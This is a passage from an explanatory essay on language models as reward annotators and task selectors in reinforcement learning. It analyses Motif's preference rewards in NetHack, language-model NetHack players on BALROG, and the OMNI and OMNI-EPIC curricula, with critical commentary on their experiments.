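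intrinsic reward(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here N(m) is the episodic count, which is 1 when the message first appears in an episode, and ε is the median of the rewards.

Suppose a message has a standardised value of 1.8, which is above the median. The agent receives a reward of 1.8 the first time the message appears, 1.8/8 = 0.225 the second time and 1.8/27 = 0.067 the third. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … approaches about 1.2, so the agent can receive at most about 2.16 from this message in one episode, however often the message appears. If the formula divided by N instead of N³, the sum would grow without limit, and a thousand appearances would give about 7.5 times the first reward.

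This is similar to ELLM's rule of rewarding each goal only once per episode. The reward network needs such a rule because its only input is the current message, so it can't distinguish a message's first appearance from its hundredth. Without the count, Motif's agents got stuck in endless loops. The count treats messages with different wording as different events, so the agent gets the full reward for its first newt kill and again for its first gecko kill. It therefore gets more reward for varied experience than for repeating one success many times.

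The threshold sets the reward for the lower half of the distribution to zero, because small differences between poor messages are mostly noise from an imperfect annotator. The agent therefore also receives 0 both for kicking the kitten and for a dull message, even if the network gives the first a far lower value. Motif's intrinsic reward encourages the agent to seek good events but doesn't directly penalise bad ones.

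### Training the agent

The agent learns with PPO, which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. Its total reward is a weighted sum of the intrinsic reward and the task reward.

Klissarov and colleagues gave the intrinsic reward a weight of 0.1. They weighted the task reward at 0.1 in the score task and at 10 in the staircase and oracle tasks, to give the agent a strong incentive to reach the goal. In some experiments they set the task reward's weight to 0, so that the agent learned from the intrinsic reward alone.

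The weights make the task reward much larger than the intrinsic reward on the oracle task. Finding the Oracle adds 10 × 50 = 500 to the sum, while the message worth 1.8 adds 0.18 on its first appearance. The agent would need nearly 2,800 such messages to match one success. The intrinsic reward still matters because the agent can collect it from the start, while it gets no task reward until it first finds the Oracle.

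The reward network stays fixed throughout this phase. Klissarov and colleagues chose this for simplicity, but if the agent gets further in the game than the players in the dataset did, the network may have to score messages that were not in its training data.

### Judging and acting

Motif builds on the idea that evaluating is often easier than generating. A language model can choose between two game messages with only a rough idea of what is good for a player in a dungeon, whereas playing would require it to interpret a screen full of symbols and choose one of dozens of actions, thousands of times in a row. In Motif, the language model is not shown the screen and needs no knowledge of the controls. The agent learns those by trial and error, which works well once rewards come often enough.

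Klissarov and colleagues cite *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) in support of this idea, but that essay makes a somewhat different argument. Sutton argues that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. Motif's annotator verifies nothing, because it gets no feedback on whether an opened door led anywhere.

Judging something isn't always easier than proposing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Some events in NetHack are similar, since it may take hundreds of steps to find out whether opening a door was worthwhile. The annotator can only guess from what people have written about such games, so experiments are needed to find out whether its guesses are good enough.

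In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) compared using language models to choose actions with using them to judge observations. They tested both in four settings: difficult web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. In the first approach, GPT-4o chose every action, with worked examples and several rounds of self-criticism. In the second, smaller open models compared observations, and the researchers trained agents on the resulting rewards without any task reward. GPT-4o matched these agents on the web tasks and did much worse in the other three settings.

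The comparison favours judging in one respect, because the agents trained on preferences practised in each environment and GPT-4o didn't. It is therefore better evidence for combining a language model's judgment with practice than for judgment alone. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and later models may act better. A further test suggests why acting was hard. Language models did poorly at telling the real next observation from a random one, or the action that led to it from a random action. When they had to write the next NetHack observation themselves, they never got it right.

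The same experiments compared preferences with other ways of getting a reward from a language model:

- In direct scoring, the model rates each observation from 0 to 5. This did nearly as well as preferences on the web tasks but fell far behind in NetHack.
- In reward as code, the model writes a program that computes the reward. Results depended heavily on whether the environment supplied suitable features for the program to read.
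- In the embedding method, the reward is the similarity between the current observation and a description of the goal. This had the lowest performance overall.

Only preferences gave useful rewards in all four settings. They probably have an advantage over direct scoring because the model doesn't have to keep to the same scale across thousands of separate queries. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) points out that methods that generate reward code need the environment's source code or a detailed description of the inputs, and can express only rewards that fit into a compact program. Motif needs captions, which NetHack already prints.

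### Paying for what may come next

Opening a door in NetHack earns no points and completes none of the tasks, but "The door opens." is among the messages with the highest reward because there may be something useful behind the door. Klissarov and colleagues call this an anticipatory reward, a reward for an event based on what is likely to follow.

People do something similar when they train a machine. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people train a simulated robot by giving it rewards. The participants used the rewards both to judge what the robot had just done and to guide what it would do next.

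Anticipatory rewards resemble a value function, which gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state onwards:

V(s) = expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, starting from state s

Suppose going through a door leads to a reward of 1 a hundred steps later. With γ at 0.99, the state at the open door has a value of about 0.37. An agent that learns from the task reward alone has to reach the final reward, usually many times, before its value estimates for the door begin to rise. Working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. An agent with an anticipatory reward receives a reward at the door, so it can start learning to open it straight away.

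In a 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues tested how closely the preference reward resembles a value function. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the preference reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal. In three larger settings, the preference reward correlated more strongly with the agents' value functions as the agents improved during training. In Wordle, its correlation with the value function of a near-perfect player was almost perfect.

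How closely the annotator's preferences resemble a value function depends on its prior knowledge. When the researchers changed the meaning of Wordle's colours, the preferences correlated very poorly with the best player's value function. In these experiments, the researchers also named the goal in the prompts and asked which observation showed more progress towards it, so we would expect some resemblance.

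Even if Motif's reward correlated perfectly with a value function, there would be an important difference: a value function predicts reward, while Motif's output is itself the reward, so the agent is rewarded for opening a door even if the room behind it is empty. With the prompt that favours gold, the reward network ranked "In what direction?" and "The door resists!" higher. Klissarov and colleagues link both messages to doors and suggest that the annotator preferred them because there might be gold behind the doors. But the first message appears before the door has moved, and the second means the door stayed shut, so the agent can be rewarded for attempts that bring it no closer to gold.

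Under ELLM, the agent would be rewarded for opening the door only if ELLM's annotator had already suggested it. Motif scores events after they happen, so nobody needs to think of them beforehand or write a success detector for each one. The reward network can also score a message that the annotator never saw, based on how closely it resembles other messages.

ELLM has the advantage over Motif when the same event is useful in one place and useless in another, because its suggestions depend on the agent's situation. Motif gives "The door opens." the same value on the way to the stairs and in a dead end, and only the episodic count changes the reward. Motif also gives almost no guidance on the many screens without a message, because the empty message appears so often that the count soon reduces any reward for it to almost nothing. The 2024 comparison doesn't settle which approach is better,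 despite the poor results for embeddings, because it used one fixed description of the goal for each task.

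## What the preference reward achieved in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on the score task, the three staircase tasks and the oracle task. They trained agents on the task reward alone, the preference reward alone, or the weighted sum of the two. The main results are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds. At the reported speed of about 20,000 game steps per second, one run of 2 billion steps takes about 28 hours.

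They also compared Motif with four other intrinsic rewards:

- RND is the prediction-error bonus.
- NovelD is a novelty bonus that builds on RND and uses episodic counts.
- E3B learns which features of an observation depend on the agent's own actions, and rewards combinations of those features that are new in the episode.
- The last is Motif without its annotator, so that every message has a value of 1.

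The researchers tried six weights for each of the first three and kept the best, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain a poor result. The fourth is the most useful control because it keeps the game's messages and removes only the annotator's judgments of them.

### More points without being paid for points

Agents trained only on the preference reward scored higher than agents trained only on the game score. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards scored higher still and learned faster. None of the four other intrinsic rewards was competitive with Motif. The researchers knew of no earlier agent trained by deep reinforcement learning on an intrinsic reward alone that had beaten one trained on the task reward in a complex game where the task reward comes fairly often.

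The score-trained agent was outscored even though it trained to maximise the score, so, discounting aside, it must have settled on a policy worse than the best one. It heads downstairs as fast as it can, because each new level brings points and often some gold. This seems to lower its final score, because deeper levels have more dangerous monsters, and the agent arrives there with a weak character and dies early.

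The agent trained on the preference reward kills more monsters, gains more experience levels and stays alive longer. The episodic count helps explain the fighting, since it favours killing many different kinds of monster. The agent trained on the sum also learns to fight, then uses its stronger character to go deeper and collect more gold. It scores more than the agent trained on only the preference reward, but doesn't live as long.

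Klissarov and colleagues also varied the weight of the task reward in the sum. The score was highest when this weight was close to the preference reward's weight of 0.1. As they raised the task reward's weight, performance tended to fall, until the agent did no better than one trained on the score alone. This fits the idea that the agent pursues quick points instead of learning skills that would help it later.

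So part of Motif's advantage comes from the score being a poor training signal. Almost any reward that kept the agent alive and fighting on the early levels might have helped. A handwritten reward that gave fixed amounts for kills, experience levels and stairs would have tested this directly, but Klissarov and colleagues did not include one. Their controls show that the annotator's ranking is better than novelty and better than treating all messages alike, but not that it is better than a reward a NetHack player could quickly write by hand.

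### What happens to the pet

Every player starts NetHack with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog, which helps by killing monsters. The score-trained agent killed its pet in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points. Agents trained on the preference reward killed the pet in 33.4% of games.

Klissarov and colleagues present this as evidence that the preference reward captures human intuition. However, because of Motif's threshold, the agent receives no direct penalty for attacking its pet. The drop from 99.4% to 33.4% may therefore come more from removing the score's incentive than from anything in the new reward that protects pets. The second figure also has a spread of 25 percentage points, so the behavior varied widely, and a third of the pets still died.

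The wider claim that Motif's agents play more like people rests on similar evidence. It is plausible, since most people would fight weak monsters before strong ones, but the researchers did not compare the agents with recordings of human games.

### Going downstairs

On the easiest staircase task, which rewards the agent for reaching the second dungeon level, Motif learned faster than the other methods, but RND ended with a higher success rate. Klissarov and colleagues don't explain this, so the following is a guess. An agent needs little guidance to find one staircase, and Motif's rewards may keep distracting it from the stairs because they return in full at the start of every game, while RND's bonus fades as its predictor learns.

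On the tasks that give a reward only at level 3 or level 4, agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents with RND. Motif made significant progress with the preference reward alone and did better with the sum of the preference and task rewards. On the oracle task, agents trained on the sum succeeded about 30% of the time, though mostly not in the intended way.

The comparison with the other baselines is less clear. According to the main results, E3B and NovelD had no advantage over RND on the sparse tasks. But according to the appendix, some baselines did help on the level 4 task when the agent also received the task reward. By elimination, the baseline that helped was probably the version of Motif in which every message is worth 1. If so, only part of Motif's success on this task is due to the annotator, and the rest comes from rewarding a variety of messages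 regardless of their meaning.

A second reason for caution about the staircase tasks is that the default prompt instructs the annotator to favour going downstairs. The preference reward therefore rewards each step of the descent these tasks require, while the task-only agent gets nothing until it has gone down two or three levels. This helps the agent, but people deliberately built that help into the prompt.

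### How much came from the prompt

The same sentence in the prompt also matters for the score, because it names as good play the events that raise the score. An agent trained only on the preference reward never receives the score, but its reward comes from an annotator that was given a short description of how to score points.

Klissarov and colleagues tested the prompt without this sentence. They call the shortened version a zero-knowledge prompt, although it still names NetHack and asks the annotator to state the goal of the game. Agents trained only on the resulting reward still performed well on the score task, so the annotator can recognize much of what counts as good play without the sentence. Including it improved the agents' scores significantly. The researchers did not report this test for the staircase tasks, where the sentence is closest to the goal.

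The shortened prompt works only because Llama 2 was trained on a lot of text about NetHack. For a game that nobody has described online, the annotator would have to rely on general common sense, and these experiments don't test how well that would work. Klissarov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the language model for such games.

A language model's preferences may fit the rules of a game but not the actions available to the agent. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a NetHack player, but the agent in the score task has no action for putting on armour or wielding a weapon. This mismatch caused the endless loops in runs without the episodic count. With the count, the exact strength of the count and the threshold made little difference.

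Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning had no significant effect on performance in the score task, whether or not the agent also received the score as a reward. Many styles of play can raise the score, so small changes in the preference reward do little harm.

### Smaller annotators and poorer data

The researchers trained agents on the level 3 staircase task with preferences from Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and success rose with model size. The 70-billion-parameter model also led to far more consistent success on the oracle task, but success on that task is poor evidence of better play.

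Smaller annotators reduce compute less than their size suggests. On their code page, Klissarov and colleagues estimate that annotating 100,000 pairs takes 32 GPU-hours with the smallest model, 40 with the middle one, and 72 with the largest. The smallest model is a tenth the size of the largest but uses almost half as many GPU-hours. It needs only one GPU, while the largest needs eight.

The dataset could also have been a source of knowledge. Motif couldn't copy the moves of the score-trained agents that supplied its messages, but the annotator could only compare events that occurred in those agents' games.

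Klissarov and colleagues tested this by setting a maximum game score of 1,300, then 1,000, 700 and 400, and each time removing every pair in which either message came from a game above the limit. In a separate test, they made the data less varied by removing the lowest- and highest-scoring games, taking 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% from each end. All the agents in these tests also received the score as task reward.

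Lowering the limit to 700 or raising the trim to 25% reduced performance only slightly, and each left about 100,000 of the original 500,000 pairs. Performance collapsed at a limit of 400 and at a trim of 35%, each of which left only a few tens of thousands of pairs. Because each cut also made the dataset smaller, the test doesn't distinguish between poor games, a lack of variety and too few examples as causes of the collapse. Randomly removing pairs to reach the same dataset sizes would have separated these causes.

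Still, the test shows that Motif does not need strong players to learn from. In some cases its agents doubled the performance of the agents that had supplied the data. Motif remains untested on data from players with no training on the score. An agent that presses random keys would seldom kill anything or find a staircase, so the annotator would have few good events to compare.

### Steering the agent with a sentence

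If one sentence in the prompt can raise the score, a different sentence should change how the agent plays. The researchers wrote three sentences, one favouring gold, one descent and one combat. They compared each agent with one trained under the prompt without hints, using five training runs and measuring only the behaviour that the sentence was meant to encourage.

| Preference in the prompt | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
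|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise gold | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Go down the dungeon | Dungeon level reached | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| Engage in combat | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

The gold and combat prompts changed the agent's behavior strongly, and the descent prompt much less. The messages that rose most in the ranking under each prompt help explain the difference. The combat prompt raised "You hit the newt." and "The goblin hits!", which appear in every fight, so the agent is often rewarded for fighting. The gold prompt raised messages about picking up a few gold pieces.

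The descent prompt raised the reward for a stranger set of messages. "You find a hidden door." makes sense, but the set also includes "You see here a whistle." and "You are lucky! Full moon tonight.", which the agent's actions can't cause. It also includes a message about swapping places with the pet, which Klissarov and colleagues suggest the annotator took as a sign of swift movement. Rewards like these would do little to help an agent descend.

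Each prompt also contained a prohibition. In the gold prompt, for example, the researchers told the annotator never to prefer players who fight or go down the dungeon. They did not report whether the gold collector fought less, and a reward without direct penalties is badly suited to enforcing such rules.

As a side effect, the combat prompt made "Really attack the little dog?" one of the messages that gained most in rank. The prompt specified combat but not an enemy, and the annotator applied it to the pet too.

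### Language models that play NetHack themselves

Motif assumes that language models judge NetHack better than they play it, which was easy to defend in 2023. When Klissarov and colleagues had a language model play the game, it made no progress, though they say much more work on the prompts might have helped.

Newer models make progress, but most of it is modest. Researchers usually measure it with the progression score from *BALROG*, which depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level a player reaches. A score of 2% means that about 2% of human games that reached the same point ended in a win.

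*AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists averages from the *BALROG* leaderboard. DeepSeek-R1 reached 1.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 2.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.8%, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2.6%. Each model plays five games by default, and the standard error for Gemini 3 Pro was 3.2 points, so one or two lucky games could account for its lead.

Better note-keeping helps weaker models. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, scored 0% when it had only its recent observations. Wu and colleagues gave it files for recording maps and plans, and it scored 0.42%. Its score rose to 1.57% after a stronger model rewrote the instructions and file formats, and to 1.85% after further training in managing the files. The part of the system that chose the moves kept the same weights throughout.

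The choice of controls matters at least as much. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* compares language models that press one key at a time with models that choose from 78 skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. Programmers wrote the code that turns each skill into key presses. Across 14 models, average progression was 0.69% with single keys and 1.98% with skills. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14, reached dungeon level 4 in 3% of games with single keys and in 84% with skills.

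This partly supports Motif's division of labour, because the same model gets much further when something else handles the individual key presses. But it also shows that GPT-5 can make sensible decisions during play once it has suitable controls, which goes beyond the annotator's judging role in Motif.

The best results so far come from models that can write and run programs while they play. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a log of every observation and action and let the model search it with code. The best of GPT-5.6's ten first attempts at the game reached 25.66%. The best single game on the *BALROG* leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, had reached 20.61%.

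Fox and colleagues then had the model play five games in a row and keep its log between them. The best game of each set averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for the same model without the log, and the best game overall reached 40.8%. All five games in a set used the same random seed, so the model could use what it had learned in earlier attempts at the same game, whereas Motif's agents face a new dungeon every time. All these figures are also for best games rather than typical ones, and even the best fell far short of winning.

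Nobody has measured Motif's agents and the 14 language models in the same way, because Klissarov and colleagues reported scores and success rates rather than progression. In-game scores allow a rough comparison. The language models averaged 84 points with single keys and 318 with skills. In Motif's dataset, a limit of 700 points left only about a fifth of the pairs, which implies that more than half of the messages came from games that scored above 700. So the score-trained agents that supplied the data often scored more than twice what the later language models averaged with skills.

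That average includes small models with as few as 3 billion parameters, and the strongest models of 2026 would probably do much better. Klissarov and colleagues had also changed the controls so that their agents could eat any item they carried, which the standard version mostly prevents. So the comparison doesn't show which approach plays better today.

The two approaches still differ in cost. The 14 models cost an average of $4.35 per game with single keys and $0.59 with skills. Motif's agent has no such cost per game.

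## Using a language model to choose which tasks are interesting

An agent that could practise any of a thousand tasks needs some way to choose among them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to help choose. At the start of an episode, the agent receives one task, such as "make stone pickaxe", and earns a reward for completing it. The model's judgment affects only how often the agent receives each task.

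### Interesting, new and learnable

Zhang and colleagues call a task interesting if it is worth learning and different enough from the tasks the agent can already do. They offer no stricter definition, because they think people can recognise an interesting task without being able to define exactly what makes it interesting.

In OMNI, how interesting a task is depends on how it compares with what the agent can do, whereas a novelty bonus such as RND depends on what the agent has seen. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an agent that keeps rearranging silverware finds endless new arrangements without gaining a skill.

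Interest also differs from learnability, which is whether the agent can get better at a task with its present abilities. An agent that can collect six pieces of wood can learn to collect seven, but there is little point in practising it. Cooking a five-course meal may be well worth learning, but an agent that can't yet cut a vegetable would make no progress on it. OMNI looks for tasks that are both learnable and interesting. It estimates learnability from the agent's record of success, and interest by querying a language model.

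### Measuring learning progress

The simplest way to choose learnable tasks is to put them in order of difficulty and move on whenever the agent masters one, but someone has to know the right order. Another method picks tasks with high regret, the gap between the best known result and the average result. But luck can keep regret high even when the agent has nothing left to learn. If success depends on a coin toss, the best result is 1 and the average is 0.5, so regret stays at 0.5 however long the agent practises.

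Learning progress avoids this problem, because a success rate that stays at 50% isn't changing. MAGELLAN, described earlier, predicts success from a goal's text. OMNI measures it directly by testing the agent on every task at regular intervals. For each task, the program first corrects the measured success rate for luck:

s = (success rate − success rate of random play) / (1 − success rate of random play)

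It then updates two moving averages:

recent ← 0.1 × s + 0.9 × recent

gradual ← 0.1 × recent + 0.9 × gradual

The gradual average lags behind the recent one, so the gap between them is wide while the agent's success is changing and closes once it settles. Before taking the gap, the program passes both averages through a function f that stretches differences at the low end:

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

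progress = |f(recent) − f(gradual)|

Progress is 0.18 when the two averages are 10% and 5%, but less than 0.01 when they are 90% and 85%. Zhang and colleagues emphasize tasks with low success rates because these are more likely to be new to the agent and give it fewer successes to learn from. As in MAGELLAN, progress is an absolute value, so the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting.

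The measure comes from Kanitscheider and colleagues' 2021 work on Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues added the correction for random play because f would otherwise give too little weight to tasks that are easy to complete by accident. Suppose random play succeeds 40% of the time. Without the correction, a gap between 40% and 46% would count for only 0.03. The correction turns 40% into 0 and 46% into 0.1, so the gap counts for 0.5. In Crafter, agents trained with the correction learned more tasks than those trained without it.

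Finally, the program converts these values into sampling weights, which give most of the practice to the tasks with the most progress.

### Filtering out the dull tasks

An agent that has just learned to collect one piece of wood will soon make progress on collecting two, three and so on. Learning progress alone therefore gives a lot of practice to near-copies of the same task. OMNI filters them out by sorting the whole list:

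1. The program takes the task with the highest success rate that it hasn't sorted yet and labels it interesting.
2. It gives the language model all the tasks labelled interesting so far, as things the agent can do well, and queries it about which of the remaining tasks are interesting. It labels the rejected ones boring.
3. It repeats these steps until every task has a label.

The language model can only reject tasks. A task counts as interesting if the model hasn't rejected it by the time its turn comes. In Crafter, for example, "collect wood" might come first. The model then rejects "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood", and the next task labeled interesting might be "place table".

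The program then multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. Suppose there are only two tasks, and "collect 7 wood" has a weight of 0.06 based on learning progress, while "make stone pickaxe" has a weight of 0.03. The agent would spend 67% of its practice on the first task and 33% on the second. If the model labels the first task boring, its weight falls to 0.00006, and the shares become 0.2% and 99.8%.

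### What the agents learned

For the main test in Crafter, Zhang and colleagues removed hunger, enemies and everything else to do with survival. They counted the remaining 15 of the game's 22 achievements as interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 impossible ones. The impossible tasks were only entries on the task list, and the agent always failed them.

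The table gives the median number of tasks, over ten runs, that agents learned with uniform sampling (which picks all tasks equally often), learning progress alone, and OMNI. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time, or more than 60% in AI2-THOR.

| Setting | Steps | Uniform | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter with repeats | 100 million | 4 | 55 | 82 |
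| Crafter with repeats and compound tasks | 30 million | 6 | 67 | 96 |
| Crafter with repeats and synonyms | 30 million | 80 | 302 | 307 |
| BabyAI | 100 million | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 1 million | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Uniform sampling is a weak baseline in the main Crafter test because it spends 91% of its practice on impossible tasks. The test of the language model is the comparison with learning progress alone, which led agents to learn 9 of the 15 interesting tasks, while OMNI led them to learn 14.

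OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, even though they hardly practised them. Making advanced tools requires gathering the same materials several times, so an agent that practises the advanced tasks also practises the repetitive ones. In three shorter runs with survival put back into the game, OMNI still did best.

BabyAI's grid world contains keys, balls, boxes and doors. Each task is a sequence of up to five instructions of four types: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. This gives 1,364 possible tasks, most of which are far too hard. OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, but the average success rate across all tasks stayed below 1% for every method.

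### A kitchen with no list of tasks

Zhang and colleagues' third environment was a kitchen in AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D simulator. With no list of tasks to filter, GPT-4 received the tasks that the agent could do and the ones it had failed, and proposed three new tasks at a time. For each new task, it also wrote a success check as a sequence of states that the kitchen had to pass through.

In one published example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick anything up. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. Its code for checking the slicing task required the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, then the potato to be sliced. The code didn't require the agent to hold the knife, so it was less strict than the task description.

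OMNI's agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 and 0 for the other two methods, but this comparison is the hardest to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested each agent only on tasks that its own method had produced. OMNI's test was probably easier, because the other two methods drew random tasks with up to ten stages, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. They had also asked GPT-4 for tasks that were both learnable and interesting, so the gain could have come entirely from choosing learnable tasks.

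### The argument for a learned sense of interest

Zhang and colleagues' case for using a language model has three premises:

1. When a system optimises a handwritten measure of interest, the measure stops tracking interest. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.
2. People can tell what is interesting even though they can't write down a formula for it.
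3. Language models have absorbed this ability from human writing, because people often write about what interests or bores them.

They conclude that a language model can stand in for human judgment when a system has to choose what to learn next.

The first premise has plenty of support, including the RND agent's skull-jumping in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law also applies to a language model's judgments. They expect any model of interestingness to show flaws once a system optimises against it. For instance, a generator trained to produce tasks the model rates as interesting might learn to exploit the model's mistakes. They suggest correcting this by updating the model with new human ratings.

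In the Crafter and BabyAI experiments, the language model's judgment was not under that kind of pressure, because the list of tasks was fixed and the agent earned no reward for how interesting a task was. This protection comes from how OMNI uses the judgment, so a handwritten measure used the same way would also have it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the language model with a program that converted each task description into an embedding and grouped similar descriptions together. Once a task in a group counted as interesting, the program labelled the rest of the group boring. On numerical repeats, such as "collect 7 wood" after "collect 6 wood", this worked about as well as GPT-3. The main Crafter result therefore doesn't depend on a model of human interest, since a measure of similarity between sentences is enough to recognise these repeats.

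GPT-3 did better when the list also contained compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". An agent that can do both halves gains little from practising them together. But the compound description is longer than either half, and its embedding can make the task look newer than "collect coal", which is worded much like "collect wood". The embedding method failed here because it measured the wrong thing, not because anyone had gamed it, so these experiments give some support to the third premise but don't test the first.

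### Comparing the model with an oracle

To measure how well the language model recognised interesting tasks, Zhang and colleagues built an oracle, a program that gives every task the label they considered correct. In the main Crafter and BabyAI tests, OMNI's agents did almost as well as agents trained with the oracle, and the difference was statistically significant in only one comparison. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that language models capture key aspects of what people find interesting.

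The experimenters decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, which weakens the result. In Crafter, they labeled 15 of the game's achievements as interesting, made boring tasks by adding numbers to them, and wrote both labels into the oracle. In BabyAI, the oracle counted only single-instruction tasks as interesting. The experimenters didn't survey anyone else, so near-parity with the oracle shows that the language model agreed with their own labels.

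The prompts also contained much of the answer. The first of three worked examples in the Crafter prompt marks "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting for an agent that can already collect wood. GPT-3 then had to recognise the same pattern in numbers up to ten. The examples given to GPT-4 for BabyAI state explicitly that recombining familiar instructions isn't interesting.

The compound tasks in Crafter are a better test because none of the worked examples in the published prompt contains one. GPT-3 still judged them well enough for agents to learn 96 tasks, compared with 101 using the oracle. This time, some of the differences between GPT-3 and the oracle were significant.

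In the most revealing test, Zhang and colleagues added synonymous tasks such as "gather wood", which the agent completes in exactly the same way as "collect wood". GPT-3 labeled these tasks boring, as most people surely would. But the agent received each task as a set of arbitrary word codes, which didn't show that "gather" and "collect" meant the same thing, so it had to learn each wording separately. The oracle therefore counted synonyms as interesting, and agents trained with it learned 389 tasks. OMNI's agents learned 307, hardly more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone.

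Zhang and colleagues then added about a sentence to the prompt explaining that the agent couldn't recognise synonyms. GPT-3 changed its answers, and the agents learned 393 tasks. This was a success for the method, since a fixed formula couldn't have used that information. But it also counts against the idea of copying human interest, because GPT-3's first answer was the more human one and was bad advice for this agent. The experimenters could see the mistake because they had an oracle to compare against, which they wouldn't have in a truly open-ended setting. In early trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also corrected themselves when given the agent's success rates on the different wordings, so a person might not need to spot such mistakes.

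### OMNI-EPIC: worlds written in code

OMNI's agents could practise only tasks that were possible in Crafter, BabyAI or the kitchen. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write the environments as well. A model proposes a task, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. It then writes Python code that builds the bridge in a physics simulator, places a small wheeled robot at one end, and defines the reward. The robot can drive forwards and backwards, turn, jump, or do nothing.

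In OMNI's main experiments the language model had no part in the reward, but in OMNI-EPIC it writes the reward function, which may reward the robot for staying on the bridge and for getting closer to the far end. The model also writes a separate success detector, which determines whether the task goes into the archive as learned or failed. The detector doesn't contribute to the reward, and Faldor and colleagues argue that this makes it less vulnerable to reward hacking.

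OMNI-EPIC uses language models at two stages to select interesting tasks. The task generator, Claude 3 Opus, receives five learned and five failed tasks from the archive, chosen for their similarity to one another, with instructions to propose a new task that is learnable and interesting. After the task is coded, GPT-4o compares it with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and judges whether it is interesting. If not, the program discards it before any training. Faldor and colleagues added this second check because the generator doesn't receive the whole archive, and because they think judging is often easier than producing, a view also found in Motif.

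The second check is lenient. A task passes if it meets any one of several criteria, such as being useful, surprising, or fun to watch. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected only one.

To test whether interest mattered, they ran a version without the request for interesting tasks in the generator's prompt and without the second check. Over five training runs, the full system created and solved significantly more tasks of suitable difficulty. This is better evidence than OMNI's kitchen experiment, because both versions used a language model to propose learnable tasks. The full system also produced a wider spread of tasks in longer runs, measured with embeddings. In the shorter runs with real training, the difference in spread wasn't always significant.

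Faldor and colleagues also report a measure of progress that counts a new task only if a language model judges it interesting compared with the earlier ones. The full system did best on this measure too, but it had an advantage because it was designed to learn tasks that another language model judges interesting. Every task it learned met the extra condition, so the condition did not change its score.

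In a single run, Faldor and colleagues removed everything about learnability from the prompt but still asked for interesting tasks. The robot learned none of the generated tasks.

Faldor and colleagues present their longest run, 200 rounds of task generation, as a display of creativity. The run involved no training and assumed that the robot could complete every task, so it shows what the models could invent but gives little evidence of whether a robot could do it. One task is to clean up a building site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and putting them in the right bins. The robot can't pick anything up, but the code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the piece touches the bin, so pushing would be enough. The code doesn't match the task description, and GPT-4o's check for interest doesn't test whether they match.

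Fifty people watched videos of the robot and decided whether it had completed its task. Their answers agreed with the project's success detector 72.7% of the time, which is modest for a yes-or-no question, since guessing alone would produce a good deal of agreement. This result doesn't support the model of interestingness, because the study didn't ask participants whether any of the tasks were interesting.

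### Do language models find the same things interesting as people?

*A Matter of Interest* (2025) studies this question directly, using mathematics problems instead of games. The researchers collected people's ratings of how interesting and how difficult each problem was, then had a range of language models rate the same problems.

The study compared the models' ratings with human ratings in two ways. The first measures how closely the models' average rating for each problem follows the human average. Agreement varied between model families, and the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models did poorly on both interest and difficulty. The second compares the full spread of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other. Suppose half of a group rates a problem 1 and the other half rates it 5, while a model rates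 it 3 every time. The averages are identical, but the distance is 2. On this measure, the language models generally failed to reproduce the variety of human opinion.

OMNI needs only one label per task, so a typical opinion could be enough. A lack of varied opinions may matter more for OMNI-EPIC. Faldor and colleagues compare their archive to human culture, where researchers build on earlier ideas and publish what is new. But people disagree about which ideas are worth pursuing, and some useful ideas survive because a few people liked them. A single model that makes every decision would drop ideas that don't fit its preferences, though nobody has shown that this happens in practice.

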